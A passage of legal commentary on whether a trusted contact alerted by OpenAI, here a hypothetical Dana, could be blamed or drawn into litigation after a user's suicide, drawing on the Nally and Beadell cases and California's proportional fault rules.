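Leo's family may not care about these distinctions. They could find a message on Dana's phone marked 11.50 and ask why she didn't ring until seven. Winning in court wouldn't necessarily end the blame. The Los Angeles Times' *Ruling in Suicide Case Deals Bitter Blow to Grieving Family* reports that Kenneth Nally's father spoke scornfully of the ruling that cleared the pastors, which came on what would have been his son's 34th birthday.

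Cannataro handled this more gently in *Beadell*. He agreed that the family could have called 911 themselves, but added that he was not suggesting they were responsible for the death. People close to Dana could likewise accept that an earlier call might have helped without holding her responsible for the attempt. This could spare her some of the guilt that contacts may feel anyway.

OpenAI might have a financial reason to blame Dana for not acting. In California, a defendant pays damages for losses such as companionship only in proportion to its own fault, so OpenAI would pay less if it showed that someone else shared the fault. That argument should fail if Dana owed Leo no duty, but she might still have to give evidence. OpenAI's guidance for contacts allows it to keep some of their information for legal reasons and to share it where the law requires. The company could promise in every invitation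 never to use a contact's failure to respond in its own defence, which would protect Dana better than telling her she isn't responsible.
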